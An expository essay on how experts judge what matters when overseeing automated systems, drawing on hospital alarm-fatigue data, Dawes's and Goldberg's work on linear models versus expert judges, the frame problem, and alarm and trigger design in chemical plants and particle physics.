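# Expert knowledge of what matters in the oversight of AI

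## Oversight and the judgement of what matters

Oversight of an AI system means directing, watching and correcting it, so that it does what it should and someone catches its failures. Much of this work happens before anything goes wrong, when someone must decide which signals the system should monitor, which changes in them deserve a person's time, and which faults are serious. Experienced practitioners usually make these decisions. Hospitals have faced the same kind of decisions since the late 1960s, when they began to put electronic monitors beside their sickest patients.

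### One monitor and its alarms

An intensive care monitor tracks the heart's electrical activity (the electrocardiogram, or ECG), blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and calculates many other values from them. It raises an alarm when a value crosses a limit or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored all the data from the monitors at 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

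People had chosen which events would make a sound. The manufacturer supplies default settings, and the hospital had changed many of them. It had reduced the alarm for a run of three to five premature beats from the highest grade to a single beep, and lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 to 130. It had also changed the alert for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a rhythm of moderate speed that starts in the heart's lower chambers, from a silent message to two beeps.

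Examples from this device are enough to define the subject's terms. A signal is a stream of measurements that a system can monitor, such as the pressure in an artery. A cue is an observable feature that a person or a model uses to reach a judgement. If the ECG suggests that the heart has stopped but the arterial pressure trace keeps pulsing as before, the steady pulse is a cue that the ECG is misleading. An anomaly is a case that differs from most others by some measure, whether or not it is important. For example, a resting heart rate of 135 is an anomaly, but whether it is an emergency depends on the patient.

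Salience is how much a signal, event or fault deserves attention, given the purpose at hand. An expert who decides whether something matters for that purpose makes a relevance judgement. The monitor's four grades of alarm, from silent text to a beep that repeats until someone responds, are in effect a hospital's written estimate of salience. Psychologists often use the word instead for whatever catches the eye or ear. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* uses it in this sense when it says that repeated alarm sounds lose their salience for nurses. A sound that nobody notices any longer may still signal something that deserves attention. In a case reported in the American press in 2010, a patient died after several low heart rate alarms that no one working on the unit could recall hearing.

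Four nurse scientists on Drew's team marked 12,671 of the rhythm alarms as true or false, following a written protocol. An alarm for asystole, which means that the heart has stopped beating, counted as false if any of the seven available ECG leads (views of the heart from different angles) showed a heartbeat, or if the arterial pressure had not fallen. Each of these is a criterion, which is one stated condition against which someone judges an output. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an output, sometimes with weights.

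### Correct, important, worth watching

People who review automated systems often fail to distinguish whether an output is correct, whether it is important, and whether the system was examining the right thing. The alarm data show that these are separate questions.

The nurse scientists found that 88.8% of the monitor alarms they checked were false. One patient with a weak ECG signal produced 45% of the sample, so this figure does not describe a typical patient. The judgements were reliable, though, as two annotators who rated the same 300 alarms agreed on 95% of them.

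A correct alarm may still be useless. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, with a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 when the alarm limit was 130. The monitor identified both the rhythm and the rate correctly, and it generated some 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues also examined alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill. They excluded one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, which left 168 true alarms. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which practice guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were cardiac arrests. The same correct label therefore covered both these arrests and episodes of no consequence.

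A further question is whether the monitor should have been tracking something at all. A third of the alarms in the study (854,901) reported premature ventricular contractions, which are early extra heartbeats. When hospital monitoring began, doctors thought these beats led to lethal rhythms. Coronary care nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs, and manufacturers wrote alarm software to find the patients who qualified for them. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. The alarms remained in use even though the original reason for them was gone.

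There was also the opposite fault, a useful signal that nobody saw. Movement such as brushing one's teeth can produce a trace that looks like ventricular tachycardia on six leads while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, often without the clean one, so a nurse who carefully checked the alarm against the screen would probably have confirmed a false alarm.

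The recordings nearly always show whether an alarm was correct (the annotators failed to classify only 15), but they don't answer the other two questions. For example, they don't show how long a run of ventricular tachycardia should last before an alarm calls a nurse. The software required six beats. The treatment guideline uses 30 seconds, which Drew and colleagues thought far too late for an alarm because of what had happened to patients whose runs lasted that long. The hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology wanted 10 seconds. Data can show what each rule would do (the 10-second rule would have removed 85% of the true alarms), but not how many unnecessary calls are worth accepting for one early warning.

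Hospitals with the same knowledge can therefore rank the same event in opposite ways. After the study, the San Francisco hospital changed its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm to a silent message, because guidelines advise no treatment for it, and expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Another hospital had raised the same alarm to the highest grade to make sure that nurses looked at each one as it occurred. Drew and colleagues found that hard to understand, with some reason. But the hospitals disagreed about what an alarm is for, and a longer recording would not have settled that.

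Data did settle the question of premature beats, but only after researchers decided to test an accepted treatment and count deaths. No number of monitor recordings could have settled it, because they included no comparison between treated and untreated patients. Even after the trial, premature beats are worth watching in patients taking a drug that delays the heart's electrical recovery, because in those patients they may warn of a lethal rhythm.

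### Attention is what runs short

A hospital can't sound every alarm and let the nurses sort them out, because their attention is limited. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained the problem in a 1971 essay. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload: thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reproduces long passages of it. Simon compared information to his neighbours' pair of rabbits, which would breed and make lettuce scarce. Information similarly makes attention scarce because "it consumes the attention of its recipients." Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the people who receive it.

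Simon concluded from this that a new computer or department relieves an organisation only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it puts out. An information system should therefore aim to cut the time managers must spend receiving information, rather than to supply everything they might need.

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a recent proposal for intensive care, puts the rule in numerical terms. It recommends that clinicians agree on an alert budget before anyone trains a model. Suppose a model scores every patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and if only one alert in five is worth acting on, about five of the six are wasted. If staff will accept only two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be worth acting on, the model must meet that standard while flagging no more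 than 1.7% of its scores. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how to start with what staff will tolerate and then require the model to fit it.

People still have to make this choice when a monitor uses machine learning. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* evaluates a monitor trained on patient records, whereas older devices use hand-written limits. The number of alarms per bed still depends on the cut-off someone picks for the monitor's score, and people also picked the event to predict and the 12-hour window.

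### Dennett's robots

Under Simon's rule, a system must hold back most of what it takes in, but it is difficult for a machine to determine what to hold back. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about robots. One robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and although R1 has this fact in its memory, it fails to infer that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

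Its designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The third model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, each of which it must first find and list, and the bomb goes off again.

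Dennett calls this the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had coined the term for the narrower problem of representing in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. The broader version concerns what Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, calls sensitivity to "context-dependent relevance".

Better knowledge would not have saved the robots. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions. It assigns 0.7864 to an audible noise from the wheels, 0.999996 to the absence of live elephants from the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. The last number matters because the robot's goal is to keep its battery intact, but nothing about the number itself shows this. Adding rules about relevance does not help a system that works by deduction either, because the system still derives all the useless conclusions and then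 derives further statements that they are useless. Dennett takes this point from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The system needs a way to ignore most of its knowledge without first going through it.

The story is good evidence that having information and selecting from it are separate abilities, and that sorting everything by relevance can take as much time as considering everything. It is much weaker evidence about machines that learn. Dennett was writing about programs that reason from explicit statements, one after another. He noted that AI researchers of the time had set learning aside, which he thought was possibly a dangerous short cut, and he declined to guess at the promise of parallel computers. Language models differ from his robots in both respects. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that they learn from data instead of following programmed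 rules, and that their attention mechanism weights every piece of the input by its relevance to the rest. Such a model does in a sense examine all its input, but it does so in parallel and fast enough that we can't predict its behaviour from R2D1's paralysis.

Direct tests are few and dated. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, a building close to collapse and mimosa in bloom, and asked which affected the route to the library. Several commercial models scored high in all five trials. The task was easier than Dennett's because Oka had already narrowed the world to ten facts. *ProRAC* (2025) found that language models reasoning about sequences of actions sometimes lost track of objects or overlooked indirect effects, as R1 did. Much stronger models have since replaced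 those in both tests, so neither result shows the limits of current systems.

The story's point that the bomb matters only in view of a purpose still holds for learned models. A learned model gets its sense of purpose from the text people wrote, the examples they selected, and the answers they ranked in the later stages of training. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the way a model was trained that it can do nothing more, and that applies here too. A model may become a very good judge of relevance, but people still have to decide whose purposes it judges by.

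### Where people stand

Organisations usually give people one of three roles in overseeing an automated system. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, as a radiologist does when signing every report that a program drafts. A human on the loop watches the system run and intervenes when something looks wrong, roughly as nurses do with their monitors. In the third role, which some writers call human in command, people set the objectives and limits, leave others to run the system and review its overall performance at intervals.

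*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related division, based on when oversight happens. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight uses records from many cases to change the system or the way people use it. A compliance layer enforces laws and contracts. The paper defines oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening when established criteria, legal provisions or professional judgement call for it, a definition written partly in response to the European Union's requirement that natural persons oversee high-risk AI. Professional judgement has to come from someone who has it, because it cannot be looked up as criteria and laws can.

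Each role uses that judgement, even output checking, which seems to need it least because the overseer judges finished outputs against a fixed standard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that picked out borderline cases, or the kinds of answer on which the AI was weak. Although their assignment was output checking, they had begun to set priorities within it.

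Setting priorities, in the strict sense, means deciding what a system should work on, what it should watch and which faults matter most. This is mainly the job of the people who set objectives and review results. The San Francisco hospital, for example, changed its default alarm settings after a month of recordings. The roles overlap, because a nurse can also adjust the limits for one patient. Drew and colleagues found that nurses often left the defaults in place whether or not they made sense, and as a result one patient set off 211 alarms an hour.

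All of this assumes that somebody knows what matters and can get that knowledge into the system. Can experts state it, as a guideline states 30 seconds, or is much of it tacit, so that it shows only in what they do? Can a machine learn the tacit part from their examples? And what do people lose if they only check outputs and no longer decide what the system should attend to?

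## Choosing what to look at and combining what is seen

A nurse deciding whether an alarm matters has to choose what to look at, perhaps the arterial pressure trace, and then combine everything on the screen into a single judgment. Psychologists treat these as separate abilities. The first is selecting cues and coding them, which means giving each cue a value on some scale, and the second is combining the values. Anyone who wants a machine to take over part of an expert's work should know which of the two the expert does well.

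### Dawes and the admissions committee

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people, especially experts, are good at selecting and coding cues and bad at combining them. He and a colleague had written that the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." Dawes was building on a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, which reviewed about 20 comparisons between forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, and forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better nearly every time, but people had chosen the facts each formula used, and Dawes thought the human skill lay in that choice.

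Dawes gave an example from his own department. In spring 1969 the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students from 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for the outstanding. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three cues in the students' applications: their score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard admissions test; their undergraduate grade point average (GPA); and how selective their undergraduate college was. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A regression, which sets the weight of each cue to fit past cases as closely as possible, had a correlation of .38 when tested on students whose records were not used to set the weights. Weighting the three cues equally gave a correlation of .48.

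The committee's figure is uncertain, as Dawes admitted in a footnote. The committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so he could use only 23 of the 111 students. By the usual formula for sampling error, a correlation of .19 among 23 people is compatible with a true value from about −.24 to .56, a range that includes the scores of both formulas. All 111 students had been admitted, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

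Larger studies have found similar results. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, and none of their ratings correlated above .06 with failure on parole over the next year. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22. The formula still forecast poorly, but the interviewers had the same facts. A later review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, found that the formula did better in 63, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), cite the review as compelling evidence in favour of formulas, although the experts did at least as well in about half of the comparisons.

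None of this tests the first half of Dawes's claim, that people select and code cues well. For that he turned to a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant and on overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. A regression on the same doctors' feature ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. The doctors had therefore recorded useful information from the slides that their overall ratings did not reflect.

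The result is neat, but the comparison is slightly unfair. Einhorn fitted the formula to survival times, while the doctors rated severity, which is a somewhat different question. But the doctors could see the whole slide, including anything the nine ratings left out.

### Adding with equal weights

It seems odd that equal weights do so well. Dawes asks readers to compare two applicants, one with a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. The units differ, so adding the raw numbers makes no sense. The remedy is to measure how far each number is above or below the average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Dawes gives no averages, so suppose that applicants have an average GRE score of 650, with a standard deviation of 100, and an average GPA of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

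The first applicant is then 1.00 above average on the test and 0.67 below on grades, for a total of 0.33. The second is 0.30 above on the test and 0.67 above on grades, for a total of 0.97, and wins. To reverse the result, a committee would have to count the test almost twice as heavily as the grades. The spread of the grades matters more here than the exact weights. With a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the totals become 0.67 and 0.63, and the first applicant wins narrowly. Dawes remarked that most judges know little about such distributions.

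As in the example, weighted sums with roughly right weights generally give nearly the same ranking as those with the best possible weights. If one total counts the first of two unrelated cues double and another counts the second double, the two totals still correlate .80. Fitted weights also vary a good deal by chance in small samples, and Dawes thought a regression needed as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights would beat equal ones on new cases.

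Adding cues together requires a higher value on each cue to point towards the same outcome whatever the other cues show. Test scores roughly meet this condition, but heart rate does not, because very low and very high rates are both dangerous. Someone would have to recode heart rate as distance from the normal range before adding it. Such recoding is part of what Dawes means by coding, and it takes knowledge of the subject.

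Choosing the cues can also involve choosing a purpose. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet with more stopping power, and opponents said that the proposed one would cause worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and arrived at three dimensions: stopping a person from firing back, serious injury, and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal, and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them. The city council accepted it. Ballistics experts had the expertise to rate the bullets, but no special authority to choose the dimensions,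 because that meant setting priorities. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were worth considering, since for each of the rest there was another bullet at least as good on both stopping power and harm, so any set of weights would have chosen one of the eight.

### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

Fitting a regression requires past outcomes, which are often unavailable. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. He suggested fitting the formula to the expert's own judgements instead. The resulting model predicts what the expert would say, yet it often predicts the truth better than the expert does.

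Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged, from 11 personality test scores per patient, how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a separate regression to predict each psychologist's judgements from the scores, so the patients' real diagnoses had no influence on the weights. For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the model agreed better with the real diagnoses than the psychologist did. (Dawes later gave the count as 26.) When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models still did better than the psychologists they were based on.

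The explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get tired, bored or distracted, and may judge the same case differently on different days. A regression keeps the average policy and drops the fluctuations. It also drops anything valid in the judgements that a weighted sum can't express, such as a score that matters only when another is high. Goldberg put the trade in an equation:

model's advantage = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

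Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the real outcome, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's judgements. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it measures how good the judge's policy is. C measures whether the parts of the judgements and outcomes that the sums leave unexplained match each other. A positive C means that the judge has some insight that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

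For the typical psychologist G was .68, Rₑ .46, Rₛ .77 and C .08, which makes the first term about .072 and the second about .046. These psychologists did see something that their models missed, but they lost more accuracy by deviating from their own policies than they gained from that insight. Replacing them with their models should therefore give a net gain of roughly .03, which matches the rise in average correlation from .28 to .31 that Goldberg observed. This gain is small, and averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists did better, reaching .35. Modelling that average made it slightly worse (.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. However, pooling takes a lot of expert time, since every expert has to judge every case.

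Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average and their models about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg replied that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers, so the result depended on how the ratios were scaled. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than the average for either the officers or their original models.

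Later reviews support the general finding. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) concluded from a meta-analysis that models of judges are more accurate than both novices and experts. However, Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers and found that people's judgements were fairly accurate on average.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether these models work because they capture an expert's sense of what counts most. They drew the weights at random, fixing only the direction of each cue. The table gives the correlations with the true outcome that Dawes reports for four of their five tasks. Two of the tasks had the same target, the grades of 90 Illinois students, but different judges.

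| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, or better. In these tasks, the experts' weights added nothing beyond knowing which cues to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Regression was clearly better than equal weighting in the first row, where 861 patients and 11 scores provided plenty of cases per cue.

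### Do experts look at the right things?

The evidence that people combine cues badly is much stronger than the evidence that experts choose them well. In most of these studies the judges did not choose the cues. Goldberg's psychologists received 11 scores from a standard test, and the Illinois judges received ten measures that the researchers had picked. The results show that when someone who knows the subject draws up the list of cues, simply adding them up can work well enough. Einhorn's pathologists did choose their features, which is why Dawes's case relies so heavily on that study.

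*Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995) lists several studies of how professionals choose cues in which people including court judges, nurses, audit managers and personnel selectors relied on very few cues or on irrelevant ones. In one of these studies, *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers* (Gaeth and Shanteau, 1984), irrelevant information swayed 12 experienced student soil judges. Lectures on the problem barely helped. Interactive training reduced the effect and made the judgements more accurate, and it still seemed to be working when the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that experts can learn to ignore a cue, and that telling them to may not be enough.

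A little expertise may even do harm. In *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) asked 14 undergraduate and 17 graduate finance students to give probabilities that the share price changes of 31 companies would fall in each of six ranges. On their measure of error, someone who called all six ranges equally likely would have scored .83. The undergraduates scored 1.15 and the graduates, who had consulted more sources, scored 1.20. Yates and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that the graduates responded to cues they wrongly believed to be predictive, though they could not rule out that the graduates had found good cues and misused them. The test was a harsh one, since share prices offer so few valid public cues that the best policy was to ignore nearly all the available information.

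Some apparently irrelevant cues are useful. Bolger suggests that the soil judges may have looked at features that didn't matter for the distinction they were making because those features matter for other distinctions they often make. He compares this with what Meehl called a broken-leg cue. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go out on a given evening, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Such facts are too rare to be included in a formula based on past cases, and people seem to be good at spotting them. In a few medical studies, doctors did better than a formula. In the two that Dawes and colleagues discuss, the doctors had seen the patients in person and may have noticed things that nobody had entered into the formula.

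People are too quick to treat a case as an exception to a formula. In the few studies that gave people a formula's answer and let them change it, they did worse than the formula alone. In one of these studies, participants were told, correctly, that a simple rule based on team standings picked baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they applied the rule less often.

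Dawes and colleagues also concede that nobody can say exactly where coding ends and combining begins. A pathologist's note that a slide "looks aggressive" could be a cue or already a verdict. Nearly every input to a formula involves some human judgement. The distinction works well for test scores and much less well for the impressions that experienced people often value most.

Kahneman and Klein make an observation that supports Dawes. In all the research comparing clinicians with formulas, they know of no case in which the clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula detected. This suggests that experts usually notice strong cues but have trouble with weak ones and with cues that predict nothing. Baseball scouts, whom Kahneman and Klein also mention, don't fit this pattern well, because they had every chance to learn and yet overlooked important facts about players and gave too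 much weight to how they looked. Someone who asks an expert what a system should watch will probably get a list of most of the important cues and several that don't belong, and should test the list against outcomes wherever outcomes exist.

### Where experience teaches the right cues

How far to trust the list depends on the field. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and soil judges, although irrelevant information influenced the soil judges. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. He placed nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups. Much of the evidence for Dawes's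 argument comes from clinical psychology and admissions, two of the fields where Shanteau found poor performance.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that it deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. There are signs before a burning building collapses, and a commander who has attended hundreds of fires has had the chance to learn them. The stock market is not regular enough to offer such cues, so a stock picker's intuition does not deserve the same trust, even after a long career. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound, since a lucky guesser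 can feel as confident as a skilled judge.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Doctors who gave drugs for premature heartbeats were also misled, because nothing they could see at the bedside showed that the drugs were doing harm.

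The two conditions may hold for one task in a person's job and not for another. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. People who oversee an AI system are probably in a similar position. They hear quickly about bad outputs that users complain about but may never hear about faults that nobody noticed, so they should be much better at judging the first kind. A new version of the system may also fail in new ways, and then cues that took months to learn are no longer valid.

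### When models learn their own features

Dawes wrote that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. That remains true of linear models, but a neural network doesn't need Einhorn's nine features. Given enough slides and the patients' survival times, it can learn which patterns in the images predict an early death, including patterns that no pathologist has named. Language models do something similar with text. Machines therefore now do a good part of the work that Dawes reserved for people.

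People still make the earlier choices, such as which variables to use and what data to record. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, in which couples who make love more often than they argue mostly turn out to be happy. He attributes this crude rule's success partly to the expertise "smuggled into the choice of variables", since a rule based on rainfall in Nigeria would have been just as simple but useless. Even a model that learns its own features depends on people to decide what to record. A network trained on slides cannot discover a warning sign in the blood, and a heart monitor could not learn to recognise toothbrushing if nobody had recorded the one lead that reveals it.

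Kahneman and Klein set five conditions for using an algorithm in place of an expert: confidence in the list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and a world that will not soon change. Learned features have made the first condition easier to meet, at least within the data available, but they don't help with the second, which is often the real obstacle in oversight. No database records how serious a fault was in the way that a hospital records a death. Dawes faced the same gap in admissions, where he cared most about how students would turn out 20 years later. He had people name the cues and say whether each counted for or against an applicant, and the cues were then added up. A written rubric for judging an AI system's outputs works in much the same way, although models now write some of the criteria too.

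The last condition may be harder to meet with learned features. Harford cites an estimate that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need five centuries of data before supposedly optimal weights reliably beat equal shares. Larger datasets reduce errors due to chance, but they don't help if the world later changes.

A network can also rely on a cue that has nothing to do with the disease, an error experts rarely make when they choose the cues themselves. Suppose that one hospital treats the sickest patients and stains its slides darker than other hospitals. A network may learn that dark slides mean an early death, and it will score well on every test that uses slides from the same hospitals. A pathologist who learned that the network was relying on the stain would reject that cue at once. The network's learned features also determine which cases count as unusual, so a fault in them can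 hide cases a person would want to see. An expert can still judge whether a cue is relevant, but only after the network has chosen it and someone has found out what it is.

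## Unusual events and important events

A program can measure how unusual a case is by comparing it with the rest of the data. It can't determine from the data alone how much the case matters, because that depends on what somebody wants to find out or prevent.

Telescope surveys record many rare events that don't matter. The star G 260-1 moves across the sky so fast that software comparing a new image with an old one reports a change each time the telescope returns to it. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that filters such reports and sends experts a nightly list of the ten strangest objects. G 260-1 appeared on the list under two different catalogue numbers. Faults in cameras and image processing are a bigger problem. *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) mentions a search in which 68% of the outliers that astronomers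 examined were false records. The SNAD team calls any statistical oddity an outlier and keeps the word anomaly for the ones that interest a scientist. In its wider sense, anomaly also covers unimportant oddities such as G 260-1.

Type Ia supernovae show that something can be important without being unusual. These exploding stars are all about equally bright, and in the 1990s astronomers measured distant ones to find out how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down. They found that it was speeding up. Each explosion was an ordinary example of a well-known class, and the discovery came from comparing the whole set with what theory predicted. A search for odd supernovae would have missed them. One later project defined an anomaly as any exploding star outside four familiar types, which included the normal Type Ia.

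People therefore have to supply the purpose. They can state beforehand which deviations matter, or they can label examples as they come up and have a program generalise from the labels.

### Reviewing a plant's alarms

Refineries and chemical works decide in advance which events warrant an alarm. Their main guides are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a handbook from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, now in its fourth edition (*Alarm Systems*, 2024). IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, combines the two to define an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Siemens (2021) concludes that an alarm should not exist if nothing unacceptable would happen without a response from the operator.

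Engineers apply this rule to one alarm at a time. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* sets out the steps. Reviewers check that the alarm is valid, then record what would happen if nobody responded, the likely cause, how the operator can confirm it and what the operator should do. Then they estimate how long the response takes, assign a priority and set the limit at which the alarm sounds.

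Suppose a tank of flammable liquid gains 1% of its capacity every minute when its inlet valve sticks open, and the liquid will spill unless an operator closes a second valve. If the operator needs eight minutes to notice the alarm, confirm the level and close the valve, the alarm must sound by the time the tank is 92% full, and a careful engineer might set it at 88%. The alarm's priority depends on how bad the spill would be and how much time there is to prevent it.

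Under the review, a reading gets an alarm when someone must act on it and not otherwise, however common or unusual it is. By this rule, the hospital alarms for premature heartbeats would have needed a new justification once doctors stopped treating most of those beats.

The standards also limit the total number of alarms. According to Emerson, which sells control systems, both guides and the international standard IEC 62682 put the most one operator can manage at a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour. The figure is based largely on the experience of the companies on the committees. A more comfortable rate is one every ten minutes, or about 150 a day. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, even this is a lot of work, because the operator has to notice each alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, act, and then watch to see whether the action worked.

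The upper limit comes to 288 alarms a day. The San Francisco hospital had 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse would exceed the limit with two patients but not with one. But the limit assumes that every alarm needs a response, and most of the hospital's alarms did not.

Averages also hide the worst moments, such as alarm floods, in which an operator is likely to miss some alarms. The safety consultancy exida gives ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood. It also reports that the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of an alarm review among the factors contributing to a 2018 gas well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

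The quality of the review depends on the judgements that go into it, and it covers only the failures that somebody on the team thought of. In a thesis on one company's alarms, Hills found that engineers gave high priority to five or six times the share of alarms that the standards allow, which leaves operators with little idea of what to deal with first. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their current number, and that companies struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of the state of the plant. A reading that requires no action may still help someone understand what is going on.

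### Choosing which collisions to keep

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, have to make similar decisions much faster. Bunches of protons cross inside its detectors up to 40 million times a second, and no computer system could store a full record of every crossing. Each experiment therefore uses a system called a trigger to select which crossings to record.

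CMS, one of the two largest experiments, holds the full readings from each crossing in temporary memory for about four microseconds. During that time, custom electronics examine a coarse summary of the crossing and pass on about 100,000 crossings a second. A computer farm then reconstructs these in more detail and keeps at most a few thousand a second.

Physicists choose which crossings to keep by their value to planned measurements, and they list the conditions in a menu with hundreds of entries. One entry might accept any crossing with a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) above a certain momentum. Another might accept a pair of energetic photons, which a decaying Higgs boson can produce. Research groups argue for their entries by showing what they could study with them and how many crossings a second the entries would use up. When a process is common but still useful, the menu may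 keep only one in a hundred or a thousand of the crossings that contain it.

New readings soon overwrite the temporary memory, so a rejected crossing leaves no record. Nobody can repeat it either, since chance determines what each collision produces. Physicists can change the menu for future collisions, but they cannot apply the new menu to old ones. If an undiscovered particle leaves a pattern that no menu entry covers, the collider could produce the particle for years without anyone knowing.

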